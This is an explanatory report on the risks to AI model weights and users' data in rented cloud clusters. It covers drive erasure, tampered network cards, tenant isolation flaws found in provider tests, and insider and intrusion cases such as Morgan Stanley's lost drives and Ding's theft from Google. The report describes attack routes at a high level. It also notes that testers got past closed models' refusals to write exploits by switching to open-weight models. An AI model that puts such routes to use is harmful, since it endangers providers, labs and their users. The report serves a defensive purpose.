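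Wiping the drives isn't always enough, because some components store their own software. The clearest example is the data processing unit, which many neoclouds use to separate tenants. Nanos and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's version is sold as a network card but is a complete computer, with its own processor, memory, operating system and management port. Its software is stored on the card, so reinstalling the server doesn't change it.

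By default, the card treats the server's administrator as trusted. That makes sense when a company runs its own machines, but on a bare-metal rental the administrator is the tenant, whom the provider is relying on the card to contain. A malicious tenant could replace the card's software, end the lease and leave the altered card for the next tenant. Nanos and colleagues checked a handful of providers for the connection between server and card that this attack requires, and found it open on at least one server. They don't report finding a card that someone had altered.

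An altered network card could help a thief get data out, because the firewall rules that the card often enforces may include a limit on outgoing traffic. If the lab encrypts its traffic before it reaches the card, the card can't read it, but it could still let the thief's traffic through. Network cards can also usually read and write parts of the server's main memory directly, for speed, so a flaw in the restrictions on that access could expose more data.

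This complicates the case for bare metal, because earlier tenants also had the whole machine, with far more power over its firmware than a virtual machine would have given them. The attacker doesn't know who will rent the server next, so a lab that leases a new cluster for several years faces much less risk than one that rents spare capacity by the week. Providers can close the gap by switching the cards to a mode that treats the server as untrusted, and by reinstalling the card's software and firmware between tenants. Both are ordinary maintenance, and a lab can ask for them in the contract.

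A departing tenant, by contrast, worries about the data it leaves behind. If a drive holds several tenants' files, the provider may erase only the departing tenant's portion. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing the whole drive where possible, because data can end up outside the area that its owner knows about. For example, a drive that detects a failing block copies the contents elsewhere and may leave the original in place.

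### What is left when the power goes off

What a retired or failed server can reveal depends mostly on which of its components keep data without power.

| Component | What it may hold | After power-off | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Weights, users' prompts and replies | Fades, normally within seconds or minutes | Cutting the power and waiting |
| Main memory | Weights while they load, encryption keys, prompts | Same | Same |
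| Flash drives | Encrypted files, local copies of weights, logs, crash files | Stays for months or years | Erasure, loss of the key, or destruction |
| Firmware chips on boards and cards | Firmware, settings, the machine's identity | Stays for years | Reinstalling firmware; withdrawing the identity |

Accelerator memory and main memory both store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away unless the machine keeps refreshing it. Chilling the chips slows the leak, which gives an attacker who reaches a running server more time to read them. But a server that has been without power for a week, such as one in storage or transit, has no data left in either kind of memory.

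Flash drives are the main problem, and an operator may not realise what is on them. A lab may keep a copy of the weights on each server's own drive so that the model restarts quickly. When an operating system runs short of memory, it can move some of the data in memory to the drive, and crash files may end up there too. If the software writes any of this data unencrypted, the data stays readable long after the server is switched off.

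### How to erase a drive

Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. They distinguish three levels. *Clearing* a drive erases every location that its user can address, which defeats someone who plugs it in and looks. *Purging* it makes recovery infeasible even in a state-of-the-art laboratory and, if possible, leaves the drive usable. *Destroying* it gives the same protection as purging but makes the drive unusable.

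The traditional way to clear a drive is to overwrite it, replacing the old data with zeros or other meaningless values. Some organisations used to overwrite a drive as many as 39 times. The guidelines now advise against repeated overwriting because it adds very little protection, and recommend purging or destroying the drive instead.

Overwriting a flash drive can miss data. Flash cells wear out, so the drive's controller spreads the wear by sending each new write to a different cell. When a user overwrites a file with zeros, the controller writes the zeros to other cells and may leave the old data in place. Drives also have spare capacity that users can't reach. The July draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of cells, of which the user can address 900. The remaining 124 gigabytes is about the size of the compressed, partial copy of a trillion-parameter model that RAND's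 figures suggest may be worth stealing, although any data left there would be scattered fragments rather than an intact file.

Many drives have a built-in command that erases all the cells, including the spare ones, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly.

Destroying the encryption key is faster. If a drive holds only encrypted data, whoever destroys every copy of the key has in effect erased the drive, however large it is, in a fraction of a second. BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, says in its summary of the final edition that the encryption must have a strength of at least 128 bits. An attacker who could try a billion billion keys per second would need about

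$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18} \text{ keys per second}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds} \approx 10^{13} \text{ years}$$

to go through them all, or ten trillion years.

Destroying a drive's encryption key fails to erase the data if the drive held unencrypted data before someone turned encryption on, because old contents may survive in areas that were never encrypted. It also fails if a forgotten backup contains a copy of the key. Keys kept outside the drive therefore call for caution, and NIST says the new edition clarifies when relying on externally managed keys may be acceptable. Cloud tenants have no access to the physical drives and can't overwrite or shred them, so, according to the draft, destroying the key may be their only workable option.

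Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on shredding for anything except the least sensitive data, because each fragment contains more data as storage gets denser. A modern flash chip can hold over a gigabyte per square millimetre, so a fragment two millimetres square might contain several gigabytes. Reading it would take a very good laboratory. A few gigabytes of weights are of little use alone, but the same fragment could hold many thousands of users' conversations. Burning or melting the drive avoids the problem. If the owner destroys the encryption key before shredding, any data left on the fragments is much less of a concern.

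### One failed drive under three arrangements

Suppose a lab saves a checkpoint of a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, and the provider's storage system spreads it evenly over 20 drives:

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes}}{20 \text{ drives}} = 10^{11} \text{ bytes} = 100 \text{ gigabytes per drive}$$

One drive's electronics fail. It no longer responds to commands, so nobody can overwrite it or trigger its built-in erase function, but its flash chips still hold 100 gigabytes of data. A technician replaces the drive and sends the failed one to the manufacturer.

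If the lab did not encrypt the checkpoint, anyone who repairs the drive's electronics can read five percent of the model. That isn't enough to run the model, but it may show how the lab arranged the layers, which is also secret. To assemble the rest, a thief needs the contents of the other 19 drives from the same checkpoint. Getting them is unlikely for a snapshot that the lab replaces within hours and more plausible for a finished model that sits in storage for a year. If the drive came from a server that answers users' requests, it might hold the whole model.

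*The lab encrypted the checkpoint and holds the key.* The manufacturer gets 100 gigabytes of data it can't read. The lab can make that data permanently unreadable by destroying the key, even if the drive no longer responds to commands. But the same key protects the other 19 drives, so the lab must first encrypt the checkpoint again under a new key, which takes a little over half an hour at one gigabyte per second. Until then, a thief inside the provider could copy the old key from the memory of a server that was using it, and use it to read discarded drives collected after they left the building as scrap. The key is too small for an egress limit to stop.

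*The provider holds the key.* Encryption still protects the checkpoint from the manufacturer and from any stranger who buys the drive, but not from the provider. A technician who keeps the drive can decrypt the checkpoint with help from a colleague who can get an account approved in the key management service (KMS). When the lab no longer wants the checkpoint, it can ask the provider to destroy the key and will receive a confirmation, but it can't check whether a backup still exists.

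Self-encrypting drives automatically encrypt everything with a key stored inside the drive, and the owner erases the data by sending a command to destroy that key. A failed drive can't execute the command. If nobody set the drive to require a password, it may decrypt its contents for anyone who gets it working again. These drives are a useful second layer of protection for a lab that has already encrypted its own files.

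### The retired server's right to request keys

A server's credentials for the KMS usually include an identity based on a secret in one of the server's chips. The provider or the lab registers this identity during installation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter arrangement in which the KMS allows decryption only if the request comes from approved code inside protected hardware. Either way, the KMS checks which machine sent the request and perhaps what software it runs, but may not check where the machine is.

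Erasing the drives leaves this identity intact, because it is meant to survive reinstallation. If a provider sells a retired server without removing it from the KMS's list, the buyer has a genuine, registered machine in a room with no guards or cameras. If the server's request can reach the KMS, it will get the key, and the buyer can take as long as necessary to attack the hardware that now holds the weights. The network should reject requests from outside the data centre, so the buyer would also need a stolen login or a badly configured connection. It is unwise to rely on the network alone, because deleting the server's entry from the list would stop the KMS from giving it the key even if a request got through.

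The operator should therefore withdraw the server's identity first, then erase its drives, and only then let it leave the building. The same applies to a board sent away for repair if it carries the chip that holds the identity. A lab can also make each machine's approval expire unless someone renews it, so that a server that has dropped out of the inventory loses its access even if nobody notices it is missing.

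### Morgan Stanley's missing drives

Large companies do lose track of retired equipment. In 2016 Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business closed two data centres, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes the case. The firm accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

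Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data. The contract was based on the assumption that a specialist firm would wipe the devices and resell them, with most of the proceeds going to Morgan Stanley. The specialist kept a database of every device, which Morgan Stanley could have checked at any time but never did. Early in the job, the moving company dropped the specialist and began selling unwiped drives to another firm, which believed that someone had already erased them. That firm issued certificates confirming only that it had taken possession of the drives. The moving company passed these on as certificates of destruction to Morgan Stanley, which didn't read them, and went on billing for the erasure.

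About 4,900 devices left the two sites this way. Many held no data, but 53 were storage arrays containing roughly 1,000 drives in total. In October 2017, nearly a year after the job ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma wrote to say he had bought some of the drives on an auction site and had access to Morgan Stanley's data. Five months earlier, Morgan Stanley had lowered its risk rating for the moving company from "Moderate" to "Low". Morgan Stanley recovered another 14 drives in 2021, and forensic analysis found at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information on 13 of them. The vast majority of the drives were still missing when the SEC issued its order.

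The arrays had spread their data across several drives, as with the checkpoint in the example above. According to the SEC's order, reading an array takes a majority of its drives, in the right sequence. That requirement evidently didn't make the recovered drives safe, because even fragments of personal data are valuable.

Morgan Stanley also had devices in its branch offices that could encrypt their contents, but it didn't turn the feature on until 2018. Because of a manufacturer's flaw, the encryption then protected only new data, and older files stayed readable. The NIST draft says that an owner should not rely on destroying the key in such cases. When the firm later checked its inventory, it couldn't find 42 of these devices.

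Even a careful check of serial numbers can go wrong. In a 2017 job involving 61 servers, the moving company's certificate didn't match Morgan Stanley's records of the 244 drives inside, because each drive had more than one serial number and the two companies had recorded different ones. By the time this was discovered, the drives were gone, and Morgan Stanley had to ask the manufacturers which serial numbers belonged to the same drive.

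Morgan Stanley had a direct contract with the company that removed its equipment and a right to watch the work. A lab that rents its servers normally has neither, because the provider chooses the disposal firm, which may hire another. Such a lab would want proof that its provider avoids the failures the bank regulator found at Morgan Stanley. OCC (2020) found that Morgan Stanley's banks had failed to assess the risks of subcontracting, monitor the vendor adequately and keep a proper inventory of the customer data on the devices. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation (2023) reports that the states' investigation also found inadequate vendor controls and hardware inventories.

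The OCC fined the banks $60 million. The SEC added $35 million (SEC, *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures*, 2022), and a settlement with six states cost another $6.5 million (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Announces $6.5 Million Settlement with Morgan Stanley*, 2023). Banking Dive reports a further $60 million to settle a class action. The total, $161.5 million, is about $11 for each of the roughly 15 million customers affected. Morgan Stanley said it had not detected any unauthorised access to or misuse of clients' information (quoted in InvestmentNews, *Morgan Stanley hit with $35 million SEC fine over data security*, 2022), but it would have had no way to detect either on the drives it never found.

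## Can other customers of the same provider get in?

Anyone who rents a server from a lab's cloud provider gets a legitimate login to a machine inside the provider's network. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* gives a rental price of about $2.65 an hour for an NVIDIA H100 accelerator in May 2026, on one-year terms, so a server with eight of them costs about $509 a day. Short rentals usually cost more, but even at twice that price, a week costs about $7,100, which is within the $10,000 budget of RAND's second-weakest category of attacker. What an attacker can do with the login depends on what infrastructure they share with the lab.

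### What tenants share

| Layer | What tenants may share | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Server | One machine's processor, memory and accelerators | Containers or virtual machines, unless each tenant gets a whole server |
| Cluster-control software | The program that assigns work to servers | Permissions inside the program, or a separate copy for each tenant |
| Network | Switches and cables | Virtual networks on Ethernet, partition keys on InfiniBand |
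| Storage | Drives, and the network that leads to them | Permissions on each volume, and encryption if the tenant holds the key |
| Monitoring | The database that collects logs and measurements from every machine | The permissions of each access key |

The software that controls a cluster is usually Kubernetes, an open-source system that decides which server runs which program. Anyone who controls Kubernetes can start programs on the servers it manages and read the passwords it stores. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* guide therefore tells cloud operators to give each tenant a separate Kubernetes cluster if tenants can send commands to Kubernetes.

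Software that manages many tenants' clusters can itself have flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-73266* describes one that could let a tenant insert programs into other tenants' clusters. CLASTIX, which makes a similar product, disclosed a flaw that exposed another tenant's stored secrets and access tokens. An audit published by Cortex (2026), an open-source database for monitoring data, found that one tenant could impersonate another. A fix came out in June. Even a provider that had configured everything correctly would have had these flaws until it installed the updates.

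Networks are harder to get right because there are several of them. A modern cluster may use Ethernet to reach storage and the internet, InfiniBand to connect servers to each other, and NVLink to connect accelerators within a rack. NVIDIA's software for running bare-metal sites coordinates a different method of separating tenants on each network. If the provider makes a mistake on one, tenants can see each other on that network even if the other two are separated correctly.

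InfiniBand networks separate customers mainly with a partition key, a number that determines which machines may communicate with each other. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (*ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, 2025) explain that this key isn't enough on its own, because a malicious tenant might be able to change the partitions unless other keys protect the network's settings. They blame NVIDIA's poor documentation for the shortage of engineers who know how to set up these keys.

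### Containers, virtual machines and whole servers

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine. All the containers on a server use the same kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged program that starts containers, can let a tenant take over the whole machine, including everyone else's containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, which offers far fewer functions to attack.

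In 2025, the security firm Wiz found a flaw called NVIDIAScape in NVIDIA's toolkit for giving containers access to accelerators. Before a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the server with full privileges. The helper took some of its settings from the container, so a malicious container could make it run the attacker's code. NVIDIA released a fix, but Nanos, Nishball and Shen showed later that year that the attack still worked at more than a dozen providers.

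In 2026 it still worked at several providers, where Nanos and colleagues escaped from the container, found themselves inside a virtual machine that the provider was running it in, and stopped. They also list virtual machine escapes among their results, but describe none in comparable detail.

Virtual machines have weaknesses too, because those on the same server share its hardware. NVIDIA warns operators that data can leak through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs take turns using, and calls putting several tenants on one server "inherently less secure". Accelerators can also leak data. Stealthium's conference talk *GPUs, the next frontier* describes a 2023 flaw in which some chips didn't clear part of their memory between programs. The next program could recover about 181 megabytes per query to a language model, enough to reconstruct the reply. A frontier model fills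 all the accelerators in a server, so a lab serving one has little reason to share them with other customers, though a company running small models might well do so.

With bare metal, a tenant rents a whole physical server, so no other customer shares it. NVIDIA says this gives the best isolation at this level but costs the most, partly because the provider must clean the entire machine between tenants. Reserving all the virtual machines on a server for one tenant gives much of the same benefit, and NVIDIA recommends doing so where possible. In 2025 Nanos, Nishball and Shen found that even the top providers had not settled on a best practice. CoreWeave and Oracle favoured bare metal, while Nebius and Crusoe used virtual machines.

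### What SemiAnalysis found

The best public evidence on how well providers keep tenants apart comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Nanos. Between April and July 2026, it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. The testers had roughly the same access as a paying customer and looked only for configuration errors and flaws that were already public, some for more than three years.

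Many of the findings concerned metadata, or information about other tenants rather than their files. A thief may be able to use machine or project names to find which of a provider's thousands of machines hold a particular lab's weights. Some providers had left management controllers open to tenants, and others had not segmented their networks or had misconfigured storage permissions.

One provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard that also showed another customer's machine by mistake. The testers found that the dashboard used a single access key that could read every customer's logs and measurements. The provider separated customers only in what the dashboard displayed. The testers could see project names, how busy each customer's accelerators were, and how many requests its models were answering. The customers included banks, telecoms companies and the national intelligence agency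 of the country where the testing took place.

At another provider, the testers could see 532 machine names and connection points on a shared InfiniBand network, including those of other customers. The provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default one active. This test appears to date from November 2025, before the main round, and SemiAnalysis first published the result in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026). The testers stopped once they had the list. Seeing a machine on the network doesn't let anyone read its memory, which has separate keys. On a second provider's cluster, the one handed over before it was finished, the testers could see 80 machines, although their own four couldn't reach each other.

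In the most serious case, a provider had put tenants on the same servers under one Kubernetes cluster, with software more than two years out of date and firewall rules that didn't work. The program that controls each server was also reachable from the internet. The testers identified three possible ways to run code in another tenant's environment and built one of them in an afternoon. They had the provider set up a second tenant for them and attacked that, to avoid breaking into a stranger's systems. One of the real tenants on the same machines was a prominent company that serves open models to the public, so its users' prompts were at risk too.

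The testers did this work with AI's help. The leading closed models refused most requests to build a working attack, so the testers wrote much of the code by hand or with open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4, which thieves could also use.

Across all the tests, the exposed information belonged to banks, telecoms companies, universities, research institutions and AI labs, as well as the intelligence agency. Nanos and colleagues don't name the labs or say that any was a frontier lab. They reported every finding to the provider concerned and set a 90-day deadline. Before each deadline passed, they had either checked a fix themselves or received written confirmation of one, so the only evidence for some of the fixes is the provider's word.

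### How far to trust the tests

In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos and colleagues rarely say how many of the 25 providers had each problem, which is the paper's biggest gap. They write "at least one", "multiple" or "a handful", so readers can't check the claim in the title. They also leave most of the providers unnamed. An exception is Microsoft's Azure, where they found an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended version. This is a maintenance lapse at a very large company, but far less serious than a break-in.

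SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells market data and consulting to investors and buyers, and its security article advertised its next round of ratings. Those ratings matter to the companies it tests. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* uses the firm's top grade to market the company, including its security. When providers were slow or hostile, the testers told those providers' customers and investors about the findings. That may well have protected tenants, but it put the firm in an unusual position, because it sells advice to some of the same people.

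The providers supplied the clusters, which could bias the results in either direction. Before the 2025 round, SemiAnalysis sent providers its criteria, and some patched critical flaws they had only just learned about from the firm, so an ordinary customer's cluster might have been less secure. But a cluster delivered in a rush may lack protections the provider would normally add. Bias is less of a concern for the dashboard, because its logs came from real tenants' machines in daily use.

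vCluster, which made the software in the most serious case, largely confirms the account. *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) says the provider used vCluster's free product in a mode where tenants share servers, contrary to the documentation. Each tenant gets its own control software in that mode, but this doesn't stop an attacker who escapes from a container on a shared server. vCluster helped the provider change its design before the article came out. It adds that "No boundary survives misconfiguration" and that every kind of isolation has had flaws.

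vCluster has an interest in blaming the configuration, and it sells the recommended alternative. vCluster also tells providers that building on its product means arriving at a SemiAnalysis evaluation with the hardest security criterion already met. Its defence may be a little unfair to the provider as well. The mode it recommends became generally available only in August 2025, so if the provider's copy was as old as its other software, the safer mode may not have been on offer when it was installed.

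Providers have said less in public. The marketing team of the provider with 532 visible connection points twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase the finding. The team said it could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next*, written after the 2025 ratings, says the company's data processing units keep each customer's work "fully isolated", but this is the company's own claim.

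Other evidence points the same way, though none of it is strong. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wrote that some "top" neoclouds "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms" and that only one had satisfied him, according to *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026). That one was apparently Nebius, and Databricks is its customer. The research firm Omdia found that 43 percent of neoclouds were looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps (BizTechReports, 2026). Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* calls the failures widespread, but Hedgehog sells network software for preventing them.

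The tests show that several providers with real customers had made basic errors that a competent person could find quickly. They don't show how common such errors are across the industry, because the 25 providers aren't a random sample of the 323 that SemiAnalysis tracks. Nobody has shown that a thief exploited any of these errors.

### Does this apply to frontier labs?

Most of this evidence applies to frontier labs only indirectly. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rates managed clusters, where the provider sets up the software for customers who don't want to do it themselves. According to the August article, frontier labs instead rent bare metal, trust no part of the system by default, and generally give the provider's operators only read access. The article doesn't name the labs or cite contracts, but its claim is plausible because Measured AI also describes AI labs signing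 multi-year contracts for single-tenant sites, the largest covering about 100,000 accelerators.

How much a dedicated arrangement helps against other tenants depends on whether the lab has the servers to itself or the whole site.

| Way in for another tenant | Bare metal on a shared site | Whole site |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a container or virtual machine on the same server | Removed | Removed |
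| Shared Kubernetes | Removed if the lab runs its own | Removed if the lab runs its own |
| Shared network between servers | Remains | Removed, except for links to the provider's other sites |
| Shared storage | Remains unless the lab has its own | Usually removed |
| Provider's monitoring database | Remains | Remains if one database covers several sites |
| Management controllers | Remains if the provider leaves their network open | Remains only through the provider's central systems |
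| Software left behind by an earlier tenant | Remains | Removed if the machines are new |

Bare metal on a shared site therefore removes the flaws that let the testers run code across tenants, but not the ones that let them see 532 connection points. Such a site also falls short of RAND's SL3, because the network is shared. A lab that can't get a whole site can encrypt its traffic and stored files with its own keys. It can also ask for a physically separate InfiniBand network, so that its safety doesn't depend on an engineer deleting a default partition.

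Management controllers need particular care because bare-metal tenants have full control of their servers and could try to reach the controller from inside. NVIDIA's software for bare-metal sites is designed on the assumption that the machine can't be trusted, so it blocks access to the controller both from the server and over the network. Tenants who need a console use a separate service that checks who is currently renting the machine. A lab can ask whether its provider has equivalent protections, then test them from a rented server.

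Dedicated hardware also gives the lab more work. NVIDIA's software installs an operating system but leaves patching and configuration to the user, so the lab is responsible for any missed updates. Its researchers may still share servers through containers, and an outsider who takes over one researcher's account could try the same escapes that worked at the neoclouds.

None of this keeps out the provider. On one of the test clusters, a single key belonging to the provider gave administrator access to every server. An advantage of bare metal is that a lab can install its own operating system and leave such a key out. Limiting the provider's operators to read access stops them from altering the lab's systems, but reading the weights is enough to copy them. Read access is safe for the model only if it is restricted to data such as temperatures and error counts and excludes storage, memory and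 crash files.

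## Have cloud staff, contractors or intruders abused such access before?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights from a cloud provider's facility. But cloud staff and intruders have used comparable access to read private messages, copy trade secrets and download government email.

The known cases of copying leading models did not involve abuse of cloud access. Someone leaked Meta's LLaMA in 2023 after Meta began sending the weights to approved researchers. American officials mostly accuse Chinese labs of distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. Just Security, an online law and policy publication, traces these accusations to 2024, when Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the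 security firm CrowdStrike, calls this "theft via distillation". But distillers send prompts and collect replies, as any customer can, without access to the weights.

### How much the silence is worth

The public hears of a theft only if someone notices and discloses it. The lab may never notice that someone has copied its weights. If the theft is noticed, the provider has a reason to keep quiet to protect its reputation, and the lab has a reason to do so to avoid worrying investors. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, which doesn't include model weights. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, urged cloud providers to disclose incidents even when regulations don't require it.

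Distillation makes model theft even harder to detect. If a rival's model suddenly starts to resemble a lab's own, most people will suspect distillation, and they will probably be right. A thief running a stolen copy could therefore pass it off as a distilled model.

How far silence should reassure anyone depends on the chance that a theft would have become public. Call that chance $d$, and let $p$ be the probability someone gave to a theft before considering the silence. Afterwards the probability is

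$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20 percent. If nine in ten thefts would become public, the absence of any public report lowers the probability to about 2 percent. If only one in four would, the probability falls only to about 16 percent. These inputs are hypothetical, but $d$ clearly depends on the thief. A criminal who posted the weights online or tried to sell them would attract attention quickly, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence against that kind of theft. A state that ran a stolen copy for its own agencies would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

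The record is also short. Even if a theft happened in one year out of ten on average, there would be about a 66 percent chance of four years without one.

The five cases below are the closest public evidence on how people abuse a provider's access, and on how long they can go unnoticed.

| Type | Case | Who had access | What they took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by staff | Google, 2010 | An engineer who kept services running | Private data of four teenagers, allegedly | Complaints from children and parents |
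| Misuse by staff | Google, 2022–23 | An engineer working on data-centre software | More than 1,000 confidential files | Google noticed a later upload |
| Excessive access | Microsoft, about 2015–2025 | Engineers in China maintaining Pentagon systems | No known theft | Journalists |
| Outsider with the provider's powers | Microsoft, 2023 | Hackers linked to China, with a stolen key | Email from 22 organisations | A customer's alert |
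| Interception between sites | Google and Yahoo, reported in 2013 | US and British intelligence agencies | Users' data in bulk | Leaked documents |

The company's own monitoring gave the first warning in only one of the five cases, and most of the files had been taken months earlier. This sample is small and biased in both directions, because it leaves out thefts that nobody noticed and may leave out those that a company caught on the first day and never disclosed. None of the five cases involves a technician who opened a server. The closest publicly known cases involve careless handling of retired hardware, such as Morgan Stanley's lost drives.

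### Staff who misused their own access

In September 2010, Google confirmed that it had fired a site reliability engineer for breaking its privacy rules. People in this job could reach databases of users' emails, chat logs and other files, according to *Site Engineer Fired for Accessing Accounts* (2010), a news item from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The engineer had allegedly looked at the accounts of four teenagers he had met through a technology group in Seattle. The Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users* reports that the allegations first appeared on the gossip site Gawker and that Google declined to confirm the details.

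The Google engineer's job gave him the access, so he didn't have to defeat any security. The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails* reports that Google dismissed him after the children and their parents complained, and that it had dismissed one other employee for such a breach before. If he had read strangers' messages and kept quiet, nobody outside Google would have known to complain.

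Google's statement acknowledged that "a limited number of people will always need to access these systems", which is true of any provider. The case is good evidence of a threat to users' conversations, which an insider can read one at a time. It is weaker evidence of a threat to model weights, because the motive was personal and the amount of data was tiny. It is also 16 years old, and Google now requires staff to give a reason for each access, which would make the same behaviour harder.

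Linwei Ding's theft from Google is closer to what a frontier lab fears. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave Ding authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account. The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

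Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up was emailing Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding later founded another company in Shanghai. One of that company's documents mentioned experience with Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google had many of the controls that a lab would ask of a provider. It restricted the files to staff who needed them for their work, logged transfers out of its network, and used software and analysts to look for suspicious behaviour. Ding got past the monitoring by copying the contents into new documents instead of sending the originals. Google noticed only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that the files were a record of his work at Google, and signed a statement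 that every copy was gone.

Three weeks later Google learned that Ding had been presenting the Shanghai company to investors. It then searched old network records and found the earlier uploads, the first of them 19 months old. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when Ding was in China. The badge log alone would have placed him at the office on those days.

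In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described this as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence but upheld the theft counts. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

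The Wire China adds that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anybody. The defence called them personal notes.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding received one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

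Ding's theft happened inside a company that owns its hardware, so it isn't evidence that renting is less secure. A lab that bought all its servers would still employ people in Ding's position. But Google Cloud also leases part of these data centres to other companies, which train their own models there, and Ding's work included making accelerators run well for those customers. To them, Ding was an insider at their cloud provider. The indictment concerns Google's own secrets and doesn't accuse Ding of accessing customers' data.

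Ding did not take weights either. Even at a megabyte per file, 1,000 files come to one gigabyte, a thousandth of a one-terabyte model. An egress limit that would delay the theft of such a model for months could let one gigabyte out within hours. The case is therefore much more direct evidence of the threat to research know-how than of the threat to weights. It also shows that a background check can do little about someone who starts stealing three years after joining.

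### Engineers whose supervisors couldn't follow the work

In 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. Only US citizens with security clearances may handle the department's most sensitive data, so Microsoft paired the engineers with "digital escorts", cleared Americans who were supposed to watch the work and prevent spying or sabotage. Many of the escorts lacked the skills to judge what the engineers were doing, and some were former military personnel with little programming experience.

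The arrangement lasted about a decade. ProPublica found that Pentagon officials did not notice it through three administrations. Microsoft maintains that it told the government, but the security plan ProPublica obtained mentions neither operations in China nor foreign engineers.

After the first article, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work. ProPublica reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had used similar escorts in another government cloud, and declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the Pentagon work. In September 2025 the department banned its IT suppliers from using staff based in China on department systems. Suppliers must also keep a digital record of maintenance by their foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

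ProPublica exposed a weakness, but its reporting doesn't establish that any of the engineers stole anything. The case is better evidence that a customer can be wrong about who maintains its machines, even a customer as powerful as the Pentagon, which had explicit rules about citizenship and reviewed a written security plan. A frontier lab would rely on much the same kinds of rules and reviews.

The reporting covers government clouds and doesn't show who maintains the accelerators that frontier labs rent. A lab could find out by asking its provider for what the Pentagon now demands, which is limits on where maintenance staff may work and a record of what they did. The lab would need someone who can tell a repair from an attack to review that record, because an escort who can't do so while watching live is unlikely to do better with a log.

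### A stolen key to the provider's own systems

An outsider can also gain the same access as a cloud provider's staff without recruiting any of them. In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which the Cyber Safety Review Board links to the Chinese government, read email in Microsoft's cloud belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

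Microsoft's email service admits users by checking a token, a small piece of data stating who the user is. Microsoft's identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the email service accepts any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, so it could sign tokens in other people's names and open their email without their passwords.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed doing so. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems made the business email service accept its signatures too. Together, the delay and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on that service anywhere in the world.

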